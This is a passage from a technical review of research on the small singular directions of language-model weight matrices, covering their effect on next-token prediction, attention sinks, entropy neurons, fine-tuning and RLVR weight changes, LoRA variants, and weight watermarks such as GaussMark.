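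Moving the hidden state by one unit along the input direction vᵢ moves the logits by σᵢuᵢ. This gives D = σᵢ² and F = ½σᵢ² Varₚ(uᵢ), so

F/D = ½ Varₚ(uᵢ).

The singular value cancels in F/D, so the ratio depends on whether the plausible tokens have different entries in the output direction uᵢ. To compare the ratio across the matrix, Xu sorts the directions by singular value into twenty bands of 5% each and divides each band's F/D by that of random directions. The resulting curve is the "consequence spectrum". A band with a value of 1 changes the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as random directions do.

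### Changes of equal length in ten models

Xu tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model predicted the next token in 1,536 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each. Xu calculated the average hidden state from a calibration set of 512 documents and used the other 1,024 for testing.

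For each test document, Xu replaced the hidden state's component in one band with that component's calibration average. This removes whatever distinguishes the document in those directions. As a control, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the band, and rescaled each resulting change to the same length as the band's change. The bottom band's larger effect therefore can't come from a larger change to the hidden state.

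In every model, changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than the random changes did but affected the prediction and the loss several times as much. The prediction change was 3.5 times that of random changes in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B. Two or three of the band's directions in these models have singular values near zero, which lowers both ratios. Without those directions, the ratios rise to 7.7 and 8.5. In a variant that does not subtract the vocabulary average when computing the SVD, the ratios for the ten models range from 3.9 to 11.2, while the logit distance is 0.10 to 0.29 times that of random changes.

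The bottom band's changes replaced the most probable token in 25–48% of documents, compared with 10–29% for random changes. The share of documents in which the most probable token matched the actual next token fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for random changes.

These averages are strongly skewed by a few documents for which removing the bottom band is much worse than removing random directions of the same weight. For a typical document, it is no worse. Per unit of logit distance, removing the band changed predictions more than random changes did in 83–93% of documents. But it also moved the logits several times less, so its total effect on predictions was larger in only 47–68% of documents. The median extra loss compared with random changes was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). The 10% of documents with the largest extra loss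 accounted for 63–115% of the total. A figure above 100% means that the other documents together had lower loss than under random changes.

The consequence spectrum stays within about a factor of two of random for most bands and rises steeply over the last few. It peaks at the bottom band in every model, at 12 to 38 times random. High variance in the hidden states does not explain this. When Xu tested the directions along which the states vary most, their effect per unit of logit distance was only 0.4 to 2.5 times random.

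Removing the top band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats in nine of the ten models, at least as much as removing the bottom band did, so a peak in this ratio does not make the bottom band the most important part of the matrix. The exception was Llama 3.1, where removing the bottom band raised the loss by 0.79 nats and removing the top band raised it by 0.60. The top band has a large effect because its singular values are large. Per unit of length, F is lowest in the middle bands and above random at both ends. Staats and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed tenths of Pythia's MLP matrices.

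The result also holds at earlier positions in the text, on computer code and in two instruction-tuned models. Among these 56 further combinations, the comparison at equal length failed only for Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code. It also failed for the smallest Pythia model when Xu left the final normalisation's learned weights out of the matrix.

### Why plausible tokens differ along small directions

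The SVD of the unembedding does not weight tokens by how often a model uses them. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and the squared singular value of a direction is the sum of the squares of all the rows' coordinates along it. Suppose that, in a vocabulary of 50,000, 500 common tokens have coordinates of 1 or −1 along one direction and all other tokens have 0, so the squared singular value is 500. Along a second direction, every token has a coordinate of 0.2 or −0.2, which gives 2,000. The first direction ranks lower, but moving the hidden state one unit along it can change the difference between two common tokens' logits by 2, compared with at most 0.4 for the second direction.

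Xu proposes that the real matrices have this structure, meaning that the most probable next tokens differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little. To measure this, let w₁ and w₂ be the rows of the two most probable tokens. The share of the squared length of w₁ − w₂ that lies in a band is ‖P(w₁ − w₂)‖²/‖w₁ − w₂‖², where P projects onto the band. A difference in a random direction would have 5% of its squared length in each band.

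The bottom band's share is only about 2% for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, because its singular values are small. For two tokens drawn in proportion to how often the model predicts them, the share is 7.2 to 10.8 times as large. For the two leading candidates, it is larger by a further factor of 1.29 to 1.59. Most of the increase therefore comes from a general difference between common and rare tokens, and the particular context adds a smaller part.

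Xu tested three predictions of this account. The first is that the bands that matter most per unit of logit distance are those in which the leading candidates differ most, compared with random pairs of tokens. The results supported this, with a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 between the logarithms of the two quantities across the bands. The second is that the extra loss comes from documents whose leading candidates differ strongly along the bottom band. When Xu sorted the documents by the share of the leading pair's difference that lies in that band, the extra loss rose above zero only in groups with an average share of more than 5%.

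The account also predicts that the leading candidates gain or lose most of the probability that moves. Xu split the bottom band's extra prediction change into three parts.

| Probability moves | Share of the extra prediction change |
|---|---|
| Between the leading pair and all other tokens | 44–64% |
| Within the leading pair | 27–51% |
| Among all other tokens | 1–15% |

Most of the change involves the leading pair, but the largest part moves probability between the pair and the rest of the vocabulary. The "cup" and "glass" example describes the smaller part in the second row. In eight of the ten models, when the bottom band's change replaced the top token, the runner-up took its place less often than under random changes. The small directions therefore help separate plausible tokens from other tokens as well as from each other.

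Xu tested more directly whether the band carries the choice within the pair by replacing a document's bottom-band component with one from a second document whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In nine models, this closed a median of 15–54% of the gap between the documents' relative preferences for the two tokens, beyond what random swaps achieved. In Qwen3-8B, the estimate was 13%, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The swaps moved the preference about as much as the geometry of the rows predicts, so there is no sign that the band plays a role in the choice beyond that geometry.

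The third prediction is that the effect should fade when many tokens are plausible. Xu tested this by dividing the logits by a temperature T, which flattens the predictions as T rises. The bottom band's prediction change was 3.6 to 10.4 times random at T = 0.5 and 0.09 to 0.30 times random at T = 8. However, K must become proportional to D at high temperatures for any matrix, which weakens this support. The comparison between documents is more informative. In the Pythia models, the extra loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats for the third of documents with the most concentrated predictions and 0.01 to 0.33 nats for the third with the least concentrated.

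One possible reason why training would produce this arrangement comes from simplified linear models. In these models, the weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing during training, while those that set the odds among plausible tokens stop growing at a finite size. This would leave distinctions among plausible tokens in the smallest singular directions. The same explanation implies that the largest directions rule out implausible tokens, which Xu's data do not confirm. Xu also did not track the structure during training.

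### Truncating the unembedding

The unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns, so removing even a small share of its components saves space, unlike in a square attention matrix. In Pythia-1B, it has 50,304 rows and 2,048 columns, and removing 20% of its components saves about 17% of its stored numbers. Xu compared several ways of choosing which directions to remove, in every case replacing the removed component with its average over the calibration data, without retraining the model.

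In every model, removing the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. The difference ranged from 0.11 to 1.24 nats, and at the upper end perplexity was about 3.5 times as high as with random removal. Removing the smallest directions was also worse than random removal at 5% and 10% of the rank.

Xu then ranked the same directions by their estimated effect on the prediction:

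κᵢ = E[½ (vᵢᵀ(x − μ))² σᵢ² Varₚ(uᵢ)],

where x is the hidden state after normalisation, μ is its calibration average, and E averages over the calibration documents. The formula multiplies the squared input along a direction by the squared singular value and by the variance of the output direction among plausible tokens. Truncation by singular value uses only σᵢ. Removing the directions with the smallest κᵢ raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal at 20% of the rank, and the two rankings had at most 27% of their removed directions in common.

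Hsu and colleagues had found a similar difference inside BERT. Removing the tenth of components with the smallest singular values lowered performance by 4.9%, while removing the tenth with the smallest Fisher-weighted size lowered it by 0.2%.

SVD-LLM's whitening, which accounts for the inputs but not for which tokens are plausible, did slightly better than the ranking by κᵢ. When 20% of the rank was removed, whitening raised the loss less in nine of the ten models. Between 47% and 63% of the subspace it removed lay in the four bottom bands, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Much of the bottom of the spectrum is therefore dispensable, and the damage comes from removing all of it without accounting for the inputs.

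These findings apply to one matrix, in models with at most 8 billion parameters and texts of at most 128 tokens. Retraining might recover some of the loss. The explanation relies on rows that stand for individual tokens. Matrices inside the network do not have such rows, so the explanation cannot account for the trailing outliers in MLP matrices.

### Dark signals and attention sinks

The same directions have a different function earlier in the network, where every layer can read from and write to them through the hidden state. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least "dark" and studies them in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If layers wrote to these directions only to discard useless output, removing the dark part of the hidden state would hardly affect the loss.

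Removing the part of the hidden state that lies in the dark directions, the smallest singular directions of the output matrix, raised the loss sharply when done after an early layer, because it disrupted an attention sink. An attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus weight on a marker at the start of the text, from which the head copies little that matters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0) writes a very large vector into the marker's hidden state, almost entirely in the dark directions. Later attention heads use this vector to find the marker, and the last few layers erase it.

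To test this explanation, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the hidden states between different texts. The marker's hidden state is the same in every text, so the swap changed the hidden states of all the tokens except the marker. The loss no longer depended especially on the last 5% of directions. When Cancedda filtered only the marker's hidden state, the dependence returned. At these depths, then, the dark part of the hidden state matters mainly for a single token, the marker.

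Other trailing directions mattered less. After layer 12, Cancedda removed the quarter of the directions just above the bottom 5% and kept the dark ones, which raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Generated text also stayed coherent with filters that kept the dark directions and removed 10–20% of the others, but filters that disrupted the sink often made the model repeat itself.

Attention sinks can't explain the results at the final hidden state, because no attention layer follows it. As Xu points out, Cancedda's measurements after the last layers had already shown that removing the dark directions raised the loss more than removing the same number of random ones. But Cancedda did not make the two changes equal in length, so the greater increase in loss could have come from a larger change.

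### Entropy neurons

Directions that barely affect the logits directly can still change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size before the unembedding multiplies it. Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 that the unembedding maps to zero. The length becomes 12.5, so normalisation makes the rest of the hidden state a fifth smaller than it would otherwise be. The tokens keep their order, but a gap of 2 between the top two logits falls to 1.6. If only those two tokens are plausible, the top one's probability falls from 88% to 83%.

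*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in the last MLP layer that work this way. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the singular values of the unembedding drop sharply to near zero for roughly the last dozen of 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions.

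Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the normalisation held fixed, so that it could not respond to the change. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, in some cases all but a small fraction. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2. According to Xu, normalisation accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 and Llama 2, but only about 40% in Pythia.

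Xu's main experiment held the normalisation scale fixed, which excluded effects that act through it. When Xu let the scale change, as it would in the real model, the bottom band's effects stayed above random in all ten models. The bottom 5% is also much wider than the near-null part that the entropy neurons use. Its squared singular values average 31–41% of the whole-matrix average, which is far from zero. The directions with the very smallest singular values can affect confidence through the normalisation, while others in the bottom band affect the choice of token directly.

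### Studies that found little change

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, take the opposite view of the bottom 5% of singular directions, which they call the "reasoning subspace". They argue that it holds traces of the model's reasoning that the unembedding filters out. Their method uses a hidden state's coordinates in this subspace to detect hallucinations (false answers), and it outperformed earlier methods on a set of trivia questions. They report that removing the subspace from the unembedding causes negligible prediction error.

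Hu and colleagues justify the removal partly on the grounds that the discarded singular values hold little of the matrix's norm. This is a weak test, since a random 5% of directions would also hold only about 5% of the squared norm. They also report that the tokens the model had generated kept their high ranks after the removal. Xu repeated the removal on web text, using the same definition of the subspace, and compared it with random removals of equal length.

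| Model | Prediction change relative to random | Top token still first | Still first after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 47% | 68% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.0 | 15–16% | 5–13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3 | 15–16% | 5–13% |

The removal clearly matters in Llama. In the Qwen models, the original top token stays first more often than after random removals, but its median rank is no better. In Qwen3-8B, it fell to a median rank of 37,732, compared with 1,110 after random removals. The changes were very large in both cases because the subspace held about half or more of the hidden state's squared length. The repetition used web text instead of questions and answers, and a different scoring procedure, so it limits the claim of negligible error but doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong.

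The small and leading directions contain much the same signal about whether an answer is correct. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict correctness from the hidden state. A classifier that used only the small directions did well, but adding the small directions to the leading ones hardly improved on the leading ones alone. Successful hallucination detection from the small directions therefore doesn't show that reasoning is confined to them.

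In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. According to Xu's summary, task accuracy changed little after they removed the smallest 5–15% of the unembedding's singular values. But Joshi and colleagues write that the last few singular values play a crucial role in predictions and calibration.

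Multiple-choice accuracy could miss most of what Xu measured, because a change can alter the probabilities of the answer letters without altering their order. The letters may also differ little along the bottom band, in which case the theory predicts a small effect. In Qwen3-8B after eight tokens of code, for example, only about 5% of the difference between the two leading candidates was in the band. Measuring this share for the four answer letters would show whether the two results conflict.

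## Where fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights

Developers usually train a pretrained language model further before they release it, and comparing the weights before and after is another way to study the trailing components. If these contain only noise, later training would gain nothing by building on them, although it could still use them to store new information. Designers of fine-tuning methods have made different choices about which components to update, with one method training only the leading components and another training only the trailing ones.

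In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or coding, a program checks and rewards those answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable.

### The three-gate theory of RLVR

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models before and after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while RLVR left 36% to 92% unchanged. RLVR runs that started from the same model also tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. The researchers explain this pattern with three "gates".

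The first gate limits how far a training step can move the model's probabilities. Many RLVR algorithms maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With rewards of 1 and −1 and β = 2, a model that is right half the time would aim for 73%. Zhu and colleagues prove that a small step towards this target moves the model, in KL divergence, by at most about the distance between the target and the current model. If that movement is at most K, and the curvature (Fisher information) is at least μ in every direction of the update Δ, then for small K

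‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately.

The first proof requires the target to be close to the current model, which holds only if the penalty coefficient β is large compared with the differences in reward. Most of the researchers' runs use no penalty (β = 0), and for these they assume that clipping keeps each token's change in probability within a set factor. However, clipping only removes the incentive for larger changes and does not prevent them.

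The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights. Standard theorems limit what a change ΔW can do to a matrix:

|σₖ′ − σₖ| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ and sin θₖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where σₖ′ is the new singular value, ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the change, and θₖ is the largest angle between the spaces spanned by the first k singular directions before and after. If ‖ΔW‖₂ is 0.1 and the gap between neighbouring singular values is 2, the space rotates by at most 3°. If the gap is 0.01, the theorem sets no limit.

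These theorems apply to any small change, including one from supervised fine-tuning. The claim that RLVR avoids the leading components rests on an informal argument about curvature, not on the theorems. A budget of K allows a movement of √(2K/λ) along a direction with curvature λ, so the model can move ten times as far where the curvature is 100 times smaller. But the gradient determines which way the model moves. In a weight matrix, strong input along a direction raises both the curvature and the gradient, so a plain gradient step would tend to be larger along that direction. The bounds also cover only one step, and their sum over a long training run can be large.

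The third gate is numerical precision. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02 and an eighth as far apart near 0.002, so larger weights must move further before their stored value changes. At the learning rate in these experiments, one update moves a weight by roughly 0.000001, so many updates have to accumulate in a more precise copy before the bfloat16 value changes. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They conclude that precision only makes an existing preference for certain weights visible.

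### Drift, rotation and principal weights

Zhu and colleagues measured how far the leading directions of weight matrices rotated during training, and measured spectral drift as ‖σ′ − σ‖/‖σ‖, where σ and σ′ list a matrix's singular values before and after training. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that went through supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR, the RLVR stage left the singular values nearly identical and rotated the leading directions only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more of both changes. The same contrast appeared between two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one trained with each method, that reached similar mathematical performance.

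The comparison controls for performance but not for the size of the weight change. In the 14-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning changed 81% of the stored weights and RLVR changed 32%, so supervised fine-tuning probably made a larger change. A larger change can rotate the leading directions more, regardless of which directions it is concentrated in. Dividing drift and rotation by the norm of ΔW would help separate the effect of the change's location from the effect of its size.

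The components of a weight matrix can change even when its spectrum is stable. *ISO* (2026) finds that RLVR keeps the singular values close to those of the base model while changing the input and output directions. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which post-trained models kept their scores after rescaled singular values from the base model replaced their own.

Zhu and colleagues examined where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a weight matrix W. They used a method from Zihang Liu and colleagues, which truncates W to rank k and selects the entries with the largest absolute values in the result, called "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the entries that are small in W.

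Rounding could produce this result even if RLVR does not favor trailing components. Principal weights are often large, and large weights need larger updates before their stored values change. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights RLVR did change were mostly small in W, as expected if rounding were the cause. Measuring the updates before rounding would test this explanation.

Individual entries are also a poor guide to singular components, because every entry contributes to all of them. Training principal weights is therefore very different from training principal components. If a change affects one entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, on average only (40/4,096)², or about 0.01%, of the change's squared norm lies within the first 40 input and output directions. Even if the entry's row and column were each ten times as strongly represented in those directions, the share would be only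 about 1%.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated the value and attention-output matrices in chosen layers of a Qwen3 model without changing its outputs. After RLVR, the positions of the changed weights matched those from an unrotated run in the other layers, but not in the rotated ones. This shows that the positions depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged. The test can't show whether RLVR prefers trailing components, because the rotation preserves every singular value and even the same update would change different entries when expressed in rotated coordinates.

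The researchers also restricted which weights RLVR could train in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests. "Smallest" means smallest in absolute value.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
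| Smallest | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or smallest | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half scored about 1.5 points higher than training the principal half. This is more direct evidence than the overlap, because the two runs trained the same number of weights. But the difference is small. After 500 steps, the model with 74% of its weights trained beat the fully trained model by two points on one 30-problem test, which suggests differences of this size can arise by chance.

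The same stable spectra appeared in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of checkable rewards. SimPO also doesn't use a reference model. The first gate concerns training on the model's own current answers, so it can't fully explain the pattern in these models. Small total weight changes might be a shared cause.

### PiSSA and MiLoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin trainable matrices, usually multiplied by a scaling factor. B starts at zero and A with random numbers. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) instead starts BA as the r leading components of W and freezes the remaining components, which it describes as noisier and less essential. *MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts BA as the r trailing components and freezes the leading ones to protect existing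 knowledge. It cites LASER as evidence that the trailing components contain "noisy or long-tail information". In both methods, the frozen part and BA initially add up to W, so training starts from the unchanged model.

Both papers report gains over ordinary LoRA. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K school math problems that Llama 2 7B solved after fine-tuning. The runs in the last two rows used the same 100,000 training examples and the same rank.

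| Experiment | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA paper | 42.3 | 53.1 | – |
| MiLoRA paper, main test | 60.6 | 58.2 | 63.5 |
| MiLoRA paper, PiSSA's settings | 41.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| MiLoRA paper, its own settings | 56.6 | 51.3 | 58.6 |

PiSSA scored the same in the last two rows, while LoRA and MiLoRA gained 15 and 19 points from the change of settings. PiSSA's settings combine a low learning rate, 0.00002, with large batches of 128 examples, which allow fewer updates. The algebra shows why this favours PiSSA. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η and a gradient G, the first step changes W by approximately

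−η (G Σ σᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ + Σ σᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ G),

where the sums run over the components in the adapter. The singular values multiply the step, so PiSSA takes much larger steps than MiLoRA at the same learning rate. The Adam optimiser, which adjusts for gradient size, weakens this dependence to roughly √σᵢ but doesn't remove it.

Two independent comparisons support this explanation. *Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size on the same model and task. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, but ordinary LoRA at its best batch size beat both. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA and nine variants, including PiSSA and MiLoRA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. After tuning, the best scores were within one or two percentage points of each other. In one experiment, PiSSA's best learning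 rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. The paper links PiSSA's need for a lower rate to higher curvature at the start of training.

Of 64 earlier LoRA studies that Lee and colleagues examined, 46 used a fixed learning rate rather than tuning it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) finds that several variants outperform LoRA at low learning rates but lose most of their advantage at rates where LoRA nears its best score. The gains from PiSSA and MiLoRA could therefore come from comparing methods at a learning rate that suits only one of them, so they are weak evidence about what leading or trailing components contain.

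The two methods also restrict training less than their names suggest, because A and B can change freely after the start. Even MiLoRA's first step can connect trailing input directions to leading outputs and leading inputs to trailing output directions. (REVIVE, the editing method, removes both kinds of connection.)

Wang and colleagues measured where three fine-tuning methods change one query matrix, W, in Llama 2. For each method, they took the 64 strongest input and output directions of the weight change and calculated the norm of the part of W that connects them. This norm was 17.6 for PiSSA, 1.8 for LoRA and 1.9 for MiLoRA, compared with 43.6 for W's own leading directions and 1.5 for random ones. If MiLoRA's strongest changes had stayed in the trailing components, where it starts, its norm should have been close to zero. MiLoRA's changes do align more closely with the trailing directions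 than LoRA's. Its starting point therefore has some lasting effect, but much of the update lies outside those directions.

Avoiding the leading components may matter more than choosing the trailing ones. When Wang and colleagues started the adapter from randomly chosen components, Llama 2 solved 63.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 64.0% for trailing and 60.7% for leading components. PiSSA, which starts from the leading components, also caused the most forgetting. The fine-tuned models' loss in predicting the base model's token probabilities on Wikipedia text was 6.07 for PiSSA, 3.24 for LoRA and 2.54 for MiLoRA. Comparing the methods, each at its best learning rate, would show how much of this difference comes from PiSSA's larger steps.

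If RLVR depended on changing trailing components, MiLoRA should suit it and PiSSA should not. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the prediction about PiSSA, which gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. But *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which tested more than 12 methods, found that both PiSSA and MiLoRA led to unstable training or collapse. It attributes both failures to a focus on principal components, but MiLoRA starts from trailing ones. Something other than the choice between leading and trailing components must contribute to the failures.

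How widely an update is spread across directions may matter. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that LoRA's performance under RLVR stayed broadly stable at low ranks, then collapsed abruptly as the rank increased. In the adapters that collapsed, the updates were concentrated in relatively few directions, even though the higher rank allowed more.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also create leading components that the pretrained matrix did not have. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. They searched the ten largest components of each matrix in Llama 2 and RoBERTa. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning, which can change every weight,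 produced almost none. PiSSA also produced them.

A low-rank update creates intruders easily because it concentrates its norm in a few components. A one-component update with a norm of 10 has a singular value of 10, which may be enough to enter the top ten. Spreading the same norm evenly over 4,096 components gives each a singular value of 0.16. This fits the finding that intruders disappeared in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics with a LoRA rank of 2,048, while models with ranks up to 256 had them.

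The original singular vectors span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of them. It combines many of them, with only a small amount of each. A new leading component can therefore consist mostly of directions that used to be in the middle or at the bottom of the spectrum.

In RoBERTa models trained at several learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, a measure of forgetting. In Llama 2, the correlation was 0.59. Higher learning rates could cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also multiplied the largest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ, without further training. In Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original components of similar size increased forgetting.

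This is strong evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting. It also shows that a component can be among the largest in a matrix and still be much larger than it needs to be, even for the fine-tuning task that produced it. The control is less informative about whether intruders are the most harmful part of the update, because shrinking an original component removes pretrained knowledge. A closer comparison would shrink other parts of the LoRA update by the same norm.

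LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal task accuracy, although it forgot more at high learning rates. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each LoRA update into the weights, intruder dimensions accumulated and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks.

### Where supervised fine-tuning writes

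Staats and colleagues concluded from their BERT experiment that fine-tuning relies on the smallest singular values. Zhu and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning targets principal weights. Both claims are about supervised fine-tuning, so the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning can't explain the conflict.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "targets". Zhu and colleagues base the claim largely on PiSSA and on work by Zihang Liu and colleagues, who train only selected principal weights. Good results from such methods show that training can succeed when it is restricted to those weights, but not that unrestricted training tends to change them more than others.

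Measurements in *The Path Not Taken* suggest that supervised fine-tuning did not favor principal weights in at least one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, where it changed 99.4% of the stored weights. If half of all weights count as principal, they must make up between 49.7% and 50.3% of the changed ones, very close to the 50% expected by chance. Some principal weights may have changed by larger amounts, but this measure records only whether a weight changed.

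The studies also measured different things. Staats and colleagues removed components and tested whether the model still worked, while Zhu and colleagues measured how far the weights and leading directions had moved. The same update can produce both results. If fine-tuning raises every singular value by 0.05, a component of size 10 grows by 0.5%, while one of size 0.1 grows by 50%. Middle and trailing directions can also rotate much more than leading ones because their singular values are closer together. Fine-tuning can therefore substantially change many trailing components even if it changes the leading ones by just as much in absolute terms.

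Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning mostly preserves the leading singular vectors, which also seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results, but the two groups again used different measures. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare each new leading vector with all the original ones, so a vector that moves from 20th to 5th place still counts as preserved. Zhu and colleagues compare the spaces spanned by the first k vectors, so a vector that enters or leaves the first k counts as a large rotation. The amount of training may also matter, since some of the fine-tuning that Zhu and colleagues examined turned general models into reasoning models.

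A direct test would be to write ΔW in terms of the original singular vectors, undo the part in the trailing directions, and measure how much of the newly learned ability remains. For comparison, the test would also undo an equally large part in the leading directions. It would have to cover both BERT and a recent language model, because Staats and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to answer yes-or-no questions, while Zhu and colleagues studied models that write long solutions. Differences between the models could still explain part of the conflict.

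## Watermarks and other perturbations placed in the trailing components

A watermark in a model's weights is a deliberate change that the owner can later recognise in the weights or in the text the model generates. Random changes of equal norm harmed Llama 3 less in its trailing directions than in its leading ones, so the trailing directions look like a good place to hide a mark. A "hidden" mark can be one that is harmless to performance, hard to see in the weights, or hard to remove, and these properties can conflict. For example, a mark in a direction that no input reaches is harmless, but anyone can delete that direction without harming the model.

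### How GaussMark works

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add random noise to a single MLP matrix and use the noise as a secret key. The key ξ is a matrix of independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. The marked model generates text in the usual way, at the usual speed. To check a text, the owner runs the original model on it and computes g, the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the chosen matrix. The test statistic is

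ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (s‖g‖),

where ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

If a person or another model wrote the text, the text does not depend on the key. For any such text, ⟨ξ, g⟩ is normally distributed with standard deviation s‖g‖, so ψ follows the standard normal distribution. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1% over random draws of the key. If the marked model wrote the text, ψ tends to be positive, because adding the key changes the log-probability of a text by about ⟨ξ, g⟩ and so makes texts with a large ⟨ξ, g⟩ more likely.

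The same approximation relates signal strength to the change in the model. For a small key, the average of ψ on marked text is about s‖g‖. The KL divergence between the marked and original models, summed over the text, is about ½s²‖g‖², or half the square of that average. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens, which gives an average ψ of about 2.8. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the owner would detect about 69% of marked texts. Longer texts have larger gradients, so they are easier to detect.

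A watermark that the owner can detect from the text must therefore change the text. If a direction in the weights has no effect on the output, its gradient is zero, and a key placed there adds nothing to ψ. A key there would be harmless, but the owner could find it only by inspecting the weights.

### Detection rates and the cost in quality

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tested GaussMark on 200-token texts, along with its own extension of the method. The extension starts from a weaker key and then trains the model by reinforcement learning with ψ as the reward. A penalty during training keeps the model good at predicting human-written text. The table reports detection at a false-positive rate of 1% and the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model from the same family.

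| Model | Task | Detected, GaussMark | Detected, MarkTune | Perplexity, unmarked | Perplexity, GaussMark | Perplexity, MarkTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | News | 78.8% | 96.4% | 4.92 | 5.16 | 5.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | Long answers | 73.4% | 94.2% | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | News | 71.2% | 98.2% | 6.55 | 6.78 | 6.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | Long answers | 62.2% | 93.0% | 7.86 | 8.13 | 8.19 |

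GaussMark raised perplexity by 3% to 6%. It hardly affected scores on general knowledge questions, but it scored clearly below MarkTune on programming problems and somewhat below it on school mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also tried penalising divergence from the original model instead of poor predictions of human text. At about the same text quality as GaussMark, this version detected 79.6% of Qwen3's news texts, compared with GaussMark's 78.8%. This is consistent with a stronger signal requiring a larger departure from the original model. MarkTune does better because it allows that departure and steers it towards good text.

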